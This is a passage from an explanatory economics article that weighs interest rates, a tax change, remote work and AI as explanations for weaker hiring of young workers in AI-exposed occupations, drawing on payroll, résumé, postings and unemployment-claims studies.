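|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 400 | 300 | −25% |
| 26–30 | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| 31–40 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 41–49 | 900 | 900 | 0% |
| 50–65 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0% |
| All | 4,400 | 4,300 | −2.3% |

If employers hire no one for a year, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by a quarter, even though employers treated all ages alike. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the group, and no new 22-year-olds replace them. Older groups stay the same size because each gains as many workers from the group below as it loses.

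The example assumes that nobody leaves before retirement. But experienced people change occupations too, and a firm that has stopped hiring can't replace them. If 10% of workers of every age left during the freeze, the older groups would shrink by 10% and the youngest by 32.5%. But in the ADP records, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026. That growth would be hard to explain if employers had stopped hiring experienced people as well as beginners, although real employers only slowed their hiring.

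The example also doesn't explain why the youngest group would shrink more in occupations exposed to AI. An equally severe freeze everywhere would shrink that group by a quarter in every occupation like the one in the example, whether exposed or not. Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument therefore requires that hiring slowed most in exposed occupations, which they attribute to interest rates.

A general slowdown could still create a gap between AI-exposed jobs and other jobs if people start them at different ages. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, while cooks and warehouse workers may start at 18. A hiring freeze would then reduce the number of 22- to 25-year-olds more in the exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they find a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, and another among 18- to 21-year-olds,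 where the difference in starting ages should matter less.

The age pattern alone can't show that AI replaces beginners in particular, because anything that reduces hiring, whether AI or interest rates, will shrink the youngest group first. Iscenko and Curto Millet also find that postings for junior and senior jobs in occupations exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel, as one would expect if employers had cut hiring at all levels.

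### The same pattern after earlier recessions

If downturns alone can produce the pattern, it should also appear in downturns before generative AI. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) looked for the pattern in the government hiring data that Tucker used. They ranked industries by AI exposure and compared the top fifth with the rest, for workers aged 22 to 24 and 35 to 44. They applied the same ranking to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath. The table gives their results for 21 states, converted from logarithms to percentages.

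| Change in employment | After 2001 | After 2008–09 | Late 2025 against 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.2% | −22.8% | −13.3% |
| Young, other industries | +6.4% | −8.6% | +8.5% |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.6% | −7.4% | +2.3% |
| Older, other industries | −6.3% | −9.6% | +7.1% |
| Relative fall for the young in exposed industries | −15.5% | −17.6% | −16.3% |

The last row shows how far young workers in exposed industries fell behind other young workers, after allowing for the same difference among older workers. For the recent period:

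(0.867 / 1.085) / (1.023 / 1.071) ≈ 0.84

The relative fall was about the same size all three times, and language models can't have caused the first two. This is probably the best evidence for the view that the recent pattern is an ordinary result of weak hiring.

Unlike the earlier episodes, the recent one happened without a recession. Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs after 2001 and 2008–09 but not this time, though their recent 2.3% gain is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Meng and Chen also examined 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that did not include the 2008–09 recession. In nearly all of them, the relative change was between −8% and +9%. Anyone who blames the business cycle therefore has to explain why young workers in exposed industries fared as badly as they would in a recession while the economy kept growing.

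Meng and Chen then tested whether the gap depended on AI exposure in particular by shuffling the exposure scores among industries 999 times. A gap as large as the real one almost never appeared when they shuffled scores across the whole economy, but it appeared about 12% of the time when they shuffled only within broad sectors, such as finance. The data therefore can't clearly separate an effect of AI exposure from the sector-wide cause that Iscenko and Curto Millet suspect.

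The study also suggests that hiring alone doesn't explain the decline. Some people start a job and leave it within the same quarter. Hires account for about a fifth of the relative loss from hiring and departures combined if these short jobs are counted, and nearly two thirds if they are left out. Both counts are valid, since the change in employment is the same either way. The cohort example, in which nobody leaves, is a simplification.

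### How sensitive exposed jobs are to interest rates

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation at the suggestion of Iscenko and Curto Millet. They used estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues (2020) of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to unexpected changes in interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited the same research to support their argument, because it found that rate changes hit workers harder if their tasks were easily automated. But before ChatGPT, "easily automated" usually meant routine work, which is not the same as work that a language model can do.

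In these data, occupations more exposed to AI are on average less exposed to interest rates. Construction workers, for example, are highly exposed to rates but have little exposure to AI. Controlling for interest-rate exposure reduced the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least AI-exposed quintiles only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points, or from 19.3 to 17.4 in the sample that starts in 2021. The gap also appeared both among occupations with above-average sensitivity to rates and among those with below-average sensitivity.

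The reply depends on a measure with serious weaknesses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on industries that produce goods. The 2022 rate rises may have worked differently, for example by cutting off investment in software start-ups. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) adds that the estimates use broad groups of occupations and don't distinguish young workers from older ones.

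Controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates can't remove an effect that the sensitivity measure misses. Suppose the 2022 rate rises cut employment of young programmers by 18% and left young builders' employment unchanged, but the measure, built on older data, rates builders as sensitive and programmers as not. In a regression that controls for this measure, the 18% fall would still appear to be an effect of AI.

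Meng and Chen had the same problem with a different measure, based on how employment in 300 industries responded to unexpected interest rate changes from 2000 to 2019. Leaving out the most sensitive fifth of industries did not shrink the gap. But when they checked whether those industries had lost jobs relative to others after the 2022 rate rises, the difference was only about 3% and not statistically significant. If the measure doesn't identify which industries the rate rises hurt, controlling for it can't rule out the rises as a cause.

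Tucker estimated the effect of interest rates without relying on scores for occupations. He measured how employment, hiring and departures in each group of industries had responded over time to unexpected changes in monetary policy. On average, AI-exposed industries were not particularly sensitive to these changes. He then used the responses to calculate how much of the recent decline the unexpected rate changes up to 2023 would have caused. They could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative fall in employment by mid-2025, or at most three percentage points of the 12% fall he estimated. He found no evidence that they could explain the sudden drop in hiring.

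Tucker's figure may be too low because he counted only unexpected changes in interest rates. Investors expected many of the 2022 and 2023 increases before the Fed made them, and expected increases also make borrowing more expensive. His estimate also assumes that industries reacted as they had in the past. Even so, the effect of rates would have to be about four times his estimate to explain the whole decline.

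### What happened when rates fell

The Fed kept its policy rate above 5% until September 2024 and then began to cut it. If high rates were holding back the hiring of beginners, the gap between more and less exposed occupations should eventually have narrowed. Instead, it grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

This is weaker evidence against the interest-rate explanation than it looks, because employment takes years to reflect a fall in hiring. Suppose that in November 2022 employers cut their intake of 22-year-olds in exposed occupations by 22% and kept it there. As in the cohort example, nobody leaves early. After one year, one of the four ages in the youngest group has 22% fewer workers, after two years two of them do, and so on. The gap would be:

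- **July 2025, after 32 months:** 22% × 32/48 ≈ 15%
- **June 2026, after 43 months:** 22% × 43/48 ≈ 20%

A single cut in hiring at the end of 2022 would therefore widen the gap by nearly as much as the payroll records show, without any later cause. In that case, the gap should stop growing around the end of 2026. But real young workers change jobs more often than those in the example, so the gap should have levelled off sooner. Its continued growth into 2026 suggests that something kept pushing hiring down.

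The arithmetic also doesn't explain why hiring would stay low after rates began to fall. The recovery may be slow, since rates were still well above their early 2022 level and firms plan recruitment far ahead. But the longer hiring in exposed jobs stays weak while borrowing gets cheaper, the less likely it is that interest rates are the main reason. The evidence fits better with different main causes in different periods. Higher rates could have caused much of the fall before 2024, the year the decline first becomes noticeable in comparisons within firms.

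### The tax change for software developers

Technology companies faced another rise in costs in 2022. Under Section 174 of the tax code, American companies had long been able to deduct research and development spending from the same year's income. A 2017 law ended this for tax years beginning after 2021 and, as The Tax Adviser explains, explicitly applied the change to software development. Companies then had to deduct the cost of work done in the United States over six years, with 10% in the first year, 20% in each of the next four and 10% in the sixth.

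Higher interest rates made the Section 174 tax change harder on companies that had to borrow to pay the tax. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Will US companies hire fewer engineers due to Section 174?* gives the example of a company that earns $1 million and pays its developers $1 million. It makes no profit, but in the first year it can deduct only $100,000 of those salaries, so it owes $189,000 in tax on the other $900,000 at the 21% corporate rate. A small company without that much cash could borrow it at about 10% interest or lay off an engineer.

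The new rule mainly hurts a company's cash flow, because the company gets the remaining deductions later. In *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025) calculate that $304 million of research spending used to save a company $63.8 million in tax. Under the new rule, the savings are worth $53.0 million in present value. The after-tax cost of the research therefore rises from $240.2 million to $251.0 million, or about 4.5%.

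Cowx and colleagues measured how companies reacted by comparing those the rule already covered with those it reached later. The rule already applied to companies whose financial year ended in December 2022, but not to those whose year ended between September and November. Relative to the second group, the first cut research spending by 4.5% on average, and the most research-intensive companies cut it by 11.6%. Companies that were short of money reduced research, while those with plenty mostly maintained it and cut share buybacks and other investment instead.

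The study measures spending, not hiring, but salaries are a large part of software companies' research budgets, so some of the cut probably fell on recruitment. Quartz argues that the rule contributed to the loss of hundreds of thousands of white-collar jobs, far more than even the rule's opponents expected. In a forecast for an industry coalition, EY (2019), an accounting firm, put the direct loss at 23,400 research jobs in each of the first five years, or 67,700 jobs including suppliers and the effects of lower consumer spending.

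Section 174 is also a poor explanation for the wider pattern among graduates. It applied to experienced developers' salaries as much as to beginners', and EPI estimates that high-tech industries employ only about a tenth of college-educated workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, the gap in the payroll records barely changes. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States, which The Pragmatic Engineer describes as reversing most of the rule. The gap still kept widening over the next eleven months.

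### Few hires and few layoffs

Employers can also stop hiring without a shock to one sector. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, who do research for the St. Louis Fed, think young workers are struggling mainly because employers are hiring and firing few people. This tends to happen after a period when workers were hard to find, because firms that struggled to recruit are reluctant to let staff go. The share of new graduates with a job fell by 3.2 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, while the share among people aged 25 to 64 hardly changed.

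Iscenko and Curto Millet cite LinkedIn data suggesting that most of the fall in entry-level hiring was part of a general slowdown. By July 2025, the entry-level hiring rate was 23% below its pre-pandemic level, and the overall rate was 18% below. If entry-level hiring had fallen only as much as overall hiring, its decline would still have been more than three quarters as large. Comparisons between AI-exposed and other occupations don't measure this shared decline.

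Rodgers and Kassens estimated how much different causes contributed by relating young people's employment in the Current Population Survey to five factors that vary by state and month. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) reports that unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds rose by 3.5 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. Fewer job openings accounted for 2.9 points and growing demand for AI skills for 1.1, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Gen Z's meager job prospects may not have AI to blame*. The two add up to more than the total because other factors reduced unemployment. Demand for AI skills accounted for about a third of the rise in unemployment and 45% of the fall in the proportion of young people with a job.

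The estimates for new graduates are less favourable to the view that AI is a minor factor. The table gives them in percentage points.

| Factor | Effect on unemployment rate | Effect on share with a job |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer job openings | +2.20 | −2.64 |
| More openings that require AI skills | +1.68 | −0.79 |
| Fewer manufacturing jobs | −1.60 | +2.22 |
| Foreign-born population | −0.11 | +0.14 |
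| Women's federal employment | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| All five factors | +2.18 | −1.06 |
| Actual change | +1.98 | −3.23 |

The AI factor's effect on unemployment is about three quarters as large as that of the fall in job openings. The five factors together explain only a third of the fall in the share of graduates with a job. Taken literally, the third row means the loss of factory jobs raised this share by more than two percentage points. That seems implausible, so the manufacturing estimate probably includes the effect of some other trend, and the AI estimate may too.

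The AI factor also doesn't measure whether AI is replacing workers. Rodgers and Kassens counted job postings that ask for skills such as machine learning or generative AI. More such postings may mean that employers expect more of beginners, which is how Rodgers and Kassens interpret the result. But if an employer uses a chatbot for its junior analysts' work and stops advertising those jobs, job openings fall and this count doesn't rise. The regression would then attribute the employer's decision to the business cycle.

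For this reason, the estimates can't be used to determine how much of the decline is due to AI. They do support the claim that scarce vacancies hurt young people most. Kassens and Rodgers (2025) found in *Young Adults and the Softening U.S. Labor Market* that the scarcity raised unemployment among young people with and without degrees. But higher interest rates, uncertainty about tariffs and the use of AI could all have led employers to advertise fewer jobs.

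## The case that remote work is the cause

The shift to remote work began two years before interest rates rose. Americans worked from home on about 5% of working days in 2019, more than 60% during the pandemic and still about 25% in May 2026, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post by the economist David Deming in the newsletter Forked Lightning. Some economists think this lasting change made employers less willing to hire beginners, who need supervision and learn much of their job from the people around them.

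### Why distance makes a beginner a worse investment

At a distance, a beginner may need more supervision and learn more slowly, so training her costs the firm more and takes longer to pay off. Lambert and Schindler express this in a simple model, in which a beginner's value to the firm is:

$$V_J = \frac{p + \lambda V_S}{r + \lambda + \delta}$$

$p$ is the yearly profit from her work after subtracting her pay and the cost of the senior workers' time she uses. $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which beginners become senior, $\delta$ is the rate at which they leave, $V_S$ is the value of a senior worker, and $r$ is the interest rate.

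In an invented example, a senior worker is worth $100,000 to the firm, the interest rate is 5%, and each year 15% of beginners leave and 25% become senior. A beginner in the office brings in $5,000 a year. Working remotely, she brings in only $2,000, and the rate at which beginners become senior drops to 20%:

- **In the office:** (5,000 + 0.25 × 100,000) / 0.45 ≈ $66,700
- **Remote:** (2,000 + 0.20 × 100,000) / 0.40 = $55,000

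If beginners and senior workers are equally hard to recruit, a firm in this model hires them in proportion to their value. The beginners' share of hires would then fall from 40% to about 35%. A higher interest rate would also lower a beginner's value, so the 2022 rate rises could have added to the effect of remote work.

Deming points out that remote work also gives employers a larger pool of experienced workers to hire from. In 2019, fewer than 4% of workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace, but more than 12% of new hires now do. A bank that can recruit a trained analyst in another state has less reason to hire a new graduate and train them.

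### Feedback and hiring at one large company

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised June 2026) examines how distance from coworkers affects learning at a large American online retailer. Engineers there leave written comments on each other's code, so the researchers could measure how much feedback each engineer received.

Before the pandemic, some teams at the company's headquarters sat together, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart, often because there was no free desk near the team when someone joined. Engineers who sat with their whole team received about 24% more comments per program than those on split teams. When the offices closed in 2020, the gap shrank to about 7%. Comparing the same engineers before and after the closure, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that losing proximity reduced feedback by 18%.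 Comments from people outside the team showed no such change, which makes it unlikely that these engineers had needed more feedback before the closure.

Young and newly hired engineers lost the most feedback. The effect on their skills also seems to have lasted. While the offices were closed and everyone worked remotely, engineers who had previously sat with their team were about three percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those from split teams.

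This training had taken up senior engineers' time. Those who sat with their team wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than those on split teams, a large difference given that the typical engineer wrote only about two. The difference disappeared when the offices closed. At this company, then, senior engineers supervised less when they worked apart from beginners, and beginners learned less. The model assumes instead that distance makes supervision take up more senior time.

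The company also hired a smaller share of young engineers while its offices were closed. More than half of the engineers it recruited were under 29 before the closure, fewer than a third during it, and once again more than half after the offices reopened. Emanuel (2026) adds in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a New York Fed blog post, that the company continued to prefer experienced people for teams spread across several places. A general economic slowdown would not explain the difference between these teams and others, though experienced people may also have been more eager to apply for such jobs.

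This is good evidence that distance hinders learning, but it comes from software engineers at a single company. That company also went back to hiring young engineers in 2022 and 2023, when graduates elsewhere were starting to struggle. So remote work could explain the weak market of 2025 only by reducing hiring at employers whose teams stayed apart.

### Where the 64% comes from

Emanuel and colleagues then looked for the same effect nationwide, using the Current Population Survey. They compared graduates under 29 with older graduates, and remotable jobs, such as software engineering and marketing, with on-site jobs, such as nursing. From 2017–2019 to 2022–2024, unemployment in remotable jobs rose by 0.88 percentage points among the younger graduates and fell by 0.11 points among the older ones, a difference of 0.99 points.

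Part of that widening could have come from something that hurt young graduates in every kind of job. After subtracting the change in the age gap in on-site jobs and making some statistical adjustments, Emanuel and colleagues attribute 0.65 points to remote work. About 61% of young graduates have remotable jobs, so this would raise unemployment among all young graduates by:

0.65 × 0.61 ≈ 0.40 percentage points

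Their unemployment rate actually rose by 0.63 points, and 0.40 is about 64% of that, allowing for rounding.

The 64% figure is very uncertain. The reported statistical significance of the 0.65-point estimate implies a standard error of about 0.3 points, so remote work's share of the rise could be less than a tenth or more than the whole. The comparison is also weak evidence about people looking for their first job, because the survey has no previous job to classify them by.

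More importantly, the 64% doesn't cover 2025. Recent graduates' unemployment rose 0.9 points that year, more than the whole increase that Emanuel and colleagues set out to explain. Remote work was no longer spreading by then, so it could explain why graduates' unemployment stayed high, but it could explain a new rise only if employers were slow to change their hiring.

Emanuel and colleagues also checked whether AI could explain the pattern up to 2024. Their estimate hardly changed when they controlled for each occupation's AI exposure and allowed AI to affect young and older workers differently. They accept that AI may matter more as it spreads. Education also seems an unlikely explanation, because the study found a similar pattern among people without degrees (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

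A reader of the blog post suggested that experienced people want remote jobs and leave few for beginners. One reply in the comments was that older workers would have to switch to occupations that can be done remotely, but such switches are rare and the share of the workforce in those occupations has barely changed. This answers only part of the objection, because an experienced programmer who takes a remote job in another state competes with new graduates there without changing occupation.

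### Remote work and AI in the same regression

Lambert and Schindler looked at hiring directly, with far more data. They used 243 million records of new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They counted a hire as junior if the job title and the person's work history put it in the lowest two of seven seniority levels, and a posting as junior if it asked for no more than three years' experience.

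They measured AI exposure with the score by Eloundou and colleagues, and remote-work exposure by the share of an occupation's postings in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one day a week of remote work. The two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and electricians near the bottom.

The table shows how the junior share changed between 2017–2019 and 2023–2025, in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. The estimates compare detailed occupations within each state or region.

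| | New hires, exposure alone | New hires, both exposures | Postings, exposure alone | Postings, both exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-work exposure | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.04 | −1.12 |
| AI exposure | −1.34 | −0.41 | −0.63 | +0.11 |

Exposure to remote work and exposure to AI each seem to explain the decline in the junior share of hires when only one is in the regression. When both are included, most of the AI effect disappears, while most of the remote work effect remains. The effects also grew over time. By 2025, a difference of two standard deviations in either exposure, considered on its own, was associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share. Financial analysts and carpenters differ by roughly that much in exposure to remote work, so about one in 20 hires of financial analysts had switched from junior to senior, relative to carpenters.

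The figures for new hires are a real case of the confounding described earlier. The regression's diagnostics imply that occupations one standard deviation higher on remote work are about 0.67 standard deviations higher on AI, and vice versa. If remote work and AI have the effects estimated with both exposures, a researcher who looked only at AI would find:

−0.41 + (−1.42 × 0.67) ≈ −1.36

This is almost exactly the −1.34 in the table. About 70% of AI's apparent effect would therefore come from its overlap with remote work.

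AI may still have had an effect. The estimate of −0.41 has a standard error of 0.36, so the data are compatible with an AI effect of about −1.1 points. Lambert and Schindler say that their findings cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025 and don't rule out large effects of AI on the labour market.

The comparison may also favour remote work, because the remote-work score is based on what employers offered, while the AI score is based on what AI could do in theory. To test whether errors in the AI score could have misled them, Lambert and Schindler simulated data in which only AI mattered and added random errors to its score. Even when the errors varied as much as the true score, remote work wrongly appeared to be a cause in less than 5% of simulations. This largely rules out random errors as the explanation, but the real errors may follow a pattern. If employers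 adopted AI mainly in jobs that people already did from home, the remote-work score could partly measure AI use.

### Employers that offered remote jobs

An occupation can be suitable for remote work even if a particular employer requires people to work in the office. Lambert and Schindler therefore identified firms that advertised any remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022. They divided each firm's broad occupation groups into cells with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, and compared hiring within those cells.

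After 2022, the junior share of hires fell by 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that had advertised remote jobs than at similar firms that had not. Controlling for the remaining differences in exposure reduced this gap to 1.0 points. The results for job postings were almost the same.

This test is more convincing than the comparison of occupations because it is based on what firms did. But firms chose whether to offer remote work, and those that did may have differed in other ways, such as by adopting new technology sooner. Lambert and Schindler had no equally broad data on which firms had adopted AI, so they couldn't run the same test for AI.

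### The opposite result in payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's remote-work scores to their own analysis of the ADP records. This reduced the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least AI-exposed quintiles from 17.9 to 15.2 percentage points. If remote work were the main reason for the gap, the gap should have shrunk much more. Using an older measure instead, which only classifies jobs by whether people can do them from home, reduced the gap to 17.3 points.

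The researchers also looked separately at jobs that people can't do from home. Young workers' employment still grew more slowly in the more AI-exposed of these jobs, such as reception work. Remote work doesn't easily explain this difference. However, few jobs that people can't do from home are in the most AI-exposed quintile, so the researchers had to combine that quintile with the next one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then repeated Lambert and Schindler's regression with the payroll data. The table shows both sets of results for new hires, again in percentage points per standard deviation. The résumé figures compare 2023–2025 with 2017–2019, and the payroll figures compare 2025 with 2019.

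| | Résumé data | Payroll data |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work alone | −1.69 | −0.32 |
| Remote work, controlling for AI | −1.42 | +0.59 |
| AI alone | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| AI, controlling for remote work | −0.41 | −1.52 |

In the payroll data, the estimated effect of AI remains after accounting for remote work, but the effect of remote work disappears after accounting for AI. These estimates have problems too. Taken literally, the remote-work estimate of +0.59 means that remote work helped young people get hired, which contradicts the evidence from the online retailer. The estimate is only marginally significant, and it may reflect the difficulty of separating two exposures that overlap so much. In addition, the AI estimate for 2018, before either shock, is −0.59 relative to 2019. The junior share was therefore already moving differently in AI-exposed occupations, and the difference was more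 than a third as large as in 2025.

### Why the data sets may disagree

Lambert and Schindler define junior workers by the seniority of the job, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define them by the age of the person hired. If an employer hires a 25-year-old for an experienced analyst's job instead of hiring a trainee, the junior share falls by seniority but may not fall by age. Lambert and Schindler classed about 67% of American hires in 2019 as junior, so most of these people can't have been new graduates. Their findings may therefore describe a general shift towards experienced workers better than the difficulties of the class of 2025.

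The data also cover different people and firms. Résumé records depend on people posting their jobs online, which office workers do more often than others, although the data provider tries to correct for this. The payroll sample includes few small or new firms, so it would miss most of the effect if remote work reduced junior hiring mainly at young technology companies.

Lambert and Schindler's use of data from four countries is less likely to explain the disagreement, because higher remote-work exposure still went with a lower junior share of hires when they analysed the United States separately. Different methods don't seem to explain it either, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues used almost the same regression. Applying the age definition to the résumé data would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definition and how much from the sample.

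*Will AI Replace Juniors?*, a November 2026 study, reports that AI's apparent effect becomes much weaker "in some settings" with a control for remote work.

Remote work also doesn't easily explain why young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, unless those occupations also shifted most to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't include remote work in the regression behind this result, so they can't rule that out.

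### How remote work may have prepared jobs for AI

Deming thinks it is misleading to treat remote work and AI as competing explanations, because remote work prepared the way for AI. Junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and only 5.4% of American firms had adopted AI by early 2024. He therefore accepts that remote work came first, but thinks AI then made the problem worse.

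In Deming's account, a junior office job used to combine routine work with an apprenticeship. A new consultant did useful work, such as building spreadsheets and presentations, while learning the business from the people nearby. Remote work weakened the apprenticeship. It also forced firms to use support tickets, shared documents and chat messages for instructions that people used to give in person. Deming compares this to the introduction of shipping containers, which let ports use machines to move goods that dockworkers had loaded by hand. Once office tasks existed in a standard digital form, AI could take them over more easily.

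As evidence, Deming cites research by the economist Gregor Schubert, who found that firms that adopted remote-work technology during the pandemic were more likely to invest in AI later. This overlap makes Lambert and Schindler's test of actual adoption harder to interpret. If a company went remote in 2021, bought AI tools in 2023 and then stopped hiring trainees, the test would attribute the whole decline in hiring to remote work. Controlling for remote work could also hide part of AI's effect, just as controlling for education could.

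Even with perfect data, it may be impossible to say what share of the fall in hiring each cause accounts for. For example, a firm might expect a total profit of $30,000 from hiring a trainee, before remote work and AI each reduce it by $20,000. The firm would still make $10,000 and hire her if only one of them applied, but with both it would lose $10,000. Removing either cause would bring back the job, so each is responsible for 100% of the job's loss, and their shares add up to 200%.

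If the two causes reinforced each other in this way, the junior share should have fallen especially sharply in occupations exposed to both. Lambert and Schindler tested for this and did not find it. Exposure to both had no additional effect on the junior share of hires when they compared firms, and the fall was smaller than expected from the separate effects when they compared occupations within states. But their data end in 2025, and Deming argues that AI tools able to carry out longer tasks on their own only began to spread that May, when Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code.

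Deming also doubts that AI will always favour experienced workers, because it would have to be able to replace junior staff but never their managers. If AI keeps improving, he expects the pressure on junior jobs to spread to senior ones, which a lack of mentoring would not explain.

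## When the decline began, and what job postings show

Remote work came first, followed by higher interest rates, ChatGPT and the 2025 tariffs. Knowing when entry-level workers' prospects began to worsen should rule out any of these that came later. But estimates of that date differ by several years, depending on what researchers measure and how they account for the pandemic.

| Measure | When it turned | What happened later |
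|---|---|---|
| Postings for the most AI-exposed quintile | Peaked in March and April 2022 | Fell sharply for the rest of 2022 |
| Postings for exposed occupations, relative to others | Before 2022 | Gap stable after 2023 |
| Unemployment claims in exposed occupations | Early 2022 | Levelled off in 2023 |
| New graduates' share of the most exposed jobs | Class of 2021 | Also low for the class of 2022 |
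| Young workers' employment in exposed jobs, relative to others | Peaked in mid-2020, back to normal by late 2022 | Still falling in June 2026 |
| The same, comparing jobs inside each firm | 2024 | Later estimates uncertain |

### Job postings

Iscenko and Curto Millet used 238 million US postings from Lightcast, a company that collects job ads from more than 220,000 online sources and removes duplicates. Postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI began falling in spring 2022, about seven months before ChatGPT came out. But that spring was an unusually good time to look for work, and the data begin only six months before the pandemic, so they can't show when postings fell below their normal level.

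Three New York Fed economists, writing on Liberty Street Economics, used the Lightcast data to compare occupations highly exposed to AI with others. They counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.2 on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, which runs from 0 to 1. About 40% of workers are in occupations that score zero. In their event study, postings for highly exposed occupations began to fall behind before 2022. The trend didn't clearly change after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023, while AI use was still spreading. The economists conclude that AI may be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but isn't its main cause.

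The gap opened before 2022, but postings for the most exposed jobs did not peak until spring 2022. The two studies use different exposure scores, but both findings can be true if postings for exposed jobs were still growing in 2021, only more slowly than postings for other jobs. Restaurants and shops, for example, were rehiring after the pandemic, so the earliest part of the gap may reflect recovery in other jobs rather than weakness in office work.

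The New York Fed economists also compared junior and senior postings within highly exposed occupations. The difference between the two fluctuated without a trend, whereas junior postings should have fallen more after 2022 if AI were replacing beginners. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior postings stabilized sooner than senior ones. Lambert and Schindler found that the junior share of postings fell in AI-exposed occupations, but not after they controlled for remote work.

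This is good evidence that employers cut recruitment at every level. It is weaker evidence about who got the jobs, since an employer can advertise a junior post and hire someone with five years' experience. AI may also have made postings less reliable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling.

### Unemployment claims

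Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly records of people claiming unemployment insurance from January 2015 to October 2025. For each state and each of 22 broad occupation groups, they calculated what they call unemployment risk:

risk = 4 × claimants / (4 × claimants + employees)

Multiplying by four scales one week's claimants up to a month. Many people claim in all four weeks, so this overstates the risk. Changes over time are therefore more informative than levels. The table gives the average risk in percent for five of the groups, from most to least exposed to AI.

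| Occupation group | 2015–19 | 2020–21 | 2022 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.8 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.3 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Business and financial operations | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Construction | 11.8 | 16.9 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Risk was unusually low in 2022, so comparisons with that year look alarming. Between 2022 and 2023–25, risk rose by 87% in computer occupations and by 5% in construction. But compared with 2015–19, risk in 2023–25 was only about 19% higher in computer occupations, and it was lower in the other four groups.

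In the most exposed occupations, risk began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off in 2023. Frank and colleagues also searched statistically for sudden changes and found one in April 2022 in all five exposure quintiles. This date is less precise than it looks, because the search required changes to be at least 12 months apart and placed them exactly that far apart, in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022. The search also looked for shifts in the average level, so April 2022 may mark when risk became unusually low, not when it began to rise. The monthly data are better evidence that the rise began in early 2022.

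Frank and colleagues then tested whether ChatGPT's release still mattered once they accounted for interest rates. Unemployment risk in exposed occupations seems to rise after the release in a regression that leaves out how those occupations respond to rates, but the apparent effect disappears when the regression includes that response. They acknowledge that the data can barely separate the two explanations, because the Fed's policy rate exceeded 3% in only two months before ChatGPT came out. The result is a reason not to blame AI for everything that changed after November 2022, but it doesn't show that interest rates were the cause.

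### New graduates' first jobs

Unemployment claims leave out most new graduates, so Frank and colleagues also studied first jobs in millions of LinkedIn profiles. They measured whether each graduating class got more or less than its share of the jobs most exposed to AI. For example, if the class of 2022 took 10% of all first jobs that started in a month but 12% of those in the most exposed tenth, it was over-represented there by 20%.

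The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly the same pattern. Each was over-represented in jobs exposed to AI for about four months after graduation, and the advantage then faded. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse in their first few months and again about a year after graduating. For both classes, the shortfall was statistically significant before and after ChatGPT's release, and it did not change sharply at the release. The least exposed tenth of jobs showed no such shortfall.

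The class of 2021 entered the job market more than a year before ChatGPT came out and well before the Fed raised interest rates in March 2022, so its early difficulties count against both AI and interest rates as explanations. Remote work fits the timing better, but so do temporary effects of the pandemic, such as competition from 2020 graduates who had delayed their job search. These classes were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, not only in jobs that AI can do.

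Another of the study's results is weaker evidence against AI as a cause. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed tasks found work sooner than others, the opposite of what one would expect if AI had made their skills worthless. But the difference was only a few days, and the study's most recent syllabi date from 2017.

### The pandemic boom in exposed jobs

Payroll records support both an early start and a later effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile changed relative to the least exposed. Compared with the average for 2018 and 2019, the difference was:

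- **Mid-2020:** about +13 percentage points
- **November 2022:** about 0
- **June 2026:** about −17 percentage points

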